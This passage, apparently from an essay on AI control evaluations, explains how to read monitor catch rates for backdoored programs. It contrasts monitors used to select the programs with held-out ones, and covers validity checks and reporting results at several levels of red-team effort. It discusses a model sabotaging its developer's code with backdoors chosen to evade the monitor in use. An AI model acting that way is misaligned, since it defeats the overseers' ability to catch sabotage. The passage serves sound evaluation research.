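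The same thing can happen in a validity check. A model that mistakes a certain kind of inert program for a working backdoor will probably do so again when it checks the survivors, and a retrained copy may make the same mistake. Running the program to see whether the hidden behaviour occurs avoids relying on the model's classification.

### Which catch rate should come first

Even when every line of the table is filled in, people can disagree about which catch rate to emphasize. The argument for emphasizing held-out monitors is that comparing A's 38% with C's 54% is unfair, because the researchers picked the programs for having gotten past A. A developer who wants to know which monitor is better at finding backdoors should compare monitors that weren't used in the selection.

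The reply is that a model that wanted to sabotage its developer's code would face one particular monitor and would have a reason to write backdoors that monitor misses, so fairness to the monitor doesn't matter. For a company that uses monitor A, the 38% may be the most relevant number in the table because the backdoors were selected against A.

These arguments address two different questions, how well a monitor finds difficult backdoors in general and how well the monitor in use would hold up against an adversary that had adapted to it. A company can't answer the second question with a held-out rate, even if it switches to the held-out monitor. C caught 54% of programs that researchers had selected against A. Suppose they return to the original 1,000 programs, keep the 340 that C missed, and run C on those again. A caught 38% under the same treatment, so if C now catches 34%, it had looked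 stronger only because nobody had selected programs against it.

The 38% also depends on the red team having seen A's verdict on all 1,000 programs. If a deployed model had to guess those verdicts and guessed poorly, the catch rate would be closer to 70%. A model that wrote new kinds of backdoor to evade A could push the rate below 38%.

Chouldechova and colleagues make this point more generally about red-team success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of a quantity that has no meaning until researchers define success and the attackers' goals, resources and information. They criticise a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second counted a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of working once has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392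 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better. A catch rate measured on each red team's best of 392 drafts would be just as hard to compare with one measured on single drafts.

Control evaluations handle this by treating a catch rate as a result conditional on the red team's effort and access.

A catch rate is easier to interpret when it is reported at several levels of red-team effort. Zhang and colleagues report performance at four search budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, and a red team could similarly report the catch rate after one, three and ten rounds of selection or revision. If the rate has levelled off, more of the same work probably won't lower it much, although a different approach still might. If the rate is still falling in the last round, the final figure mostly reflects when the red team stopped. The validity check would have to be repeated at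 each level, because inert programs accumulate.

A small fall in the catch rate after selection could mean that the monitor has few consistent weaknesses or that the red team was bad at finding them. Testing the same red team on a monitor with a known weakness would help distinguish these explanations, since a team that misses the known weakness has probably missed others.

A held-out monitor stays held out only while nobody acts on its results. If the red team sees that C caught 54% of the selected programs and revises the ones C caught, C has become a selecting monitor. The next report should label C as a selecting monitor and add a new held-out monitor.
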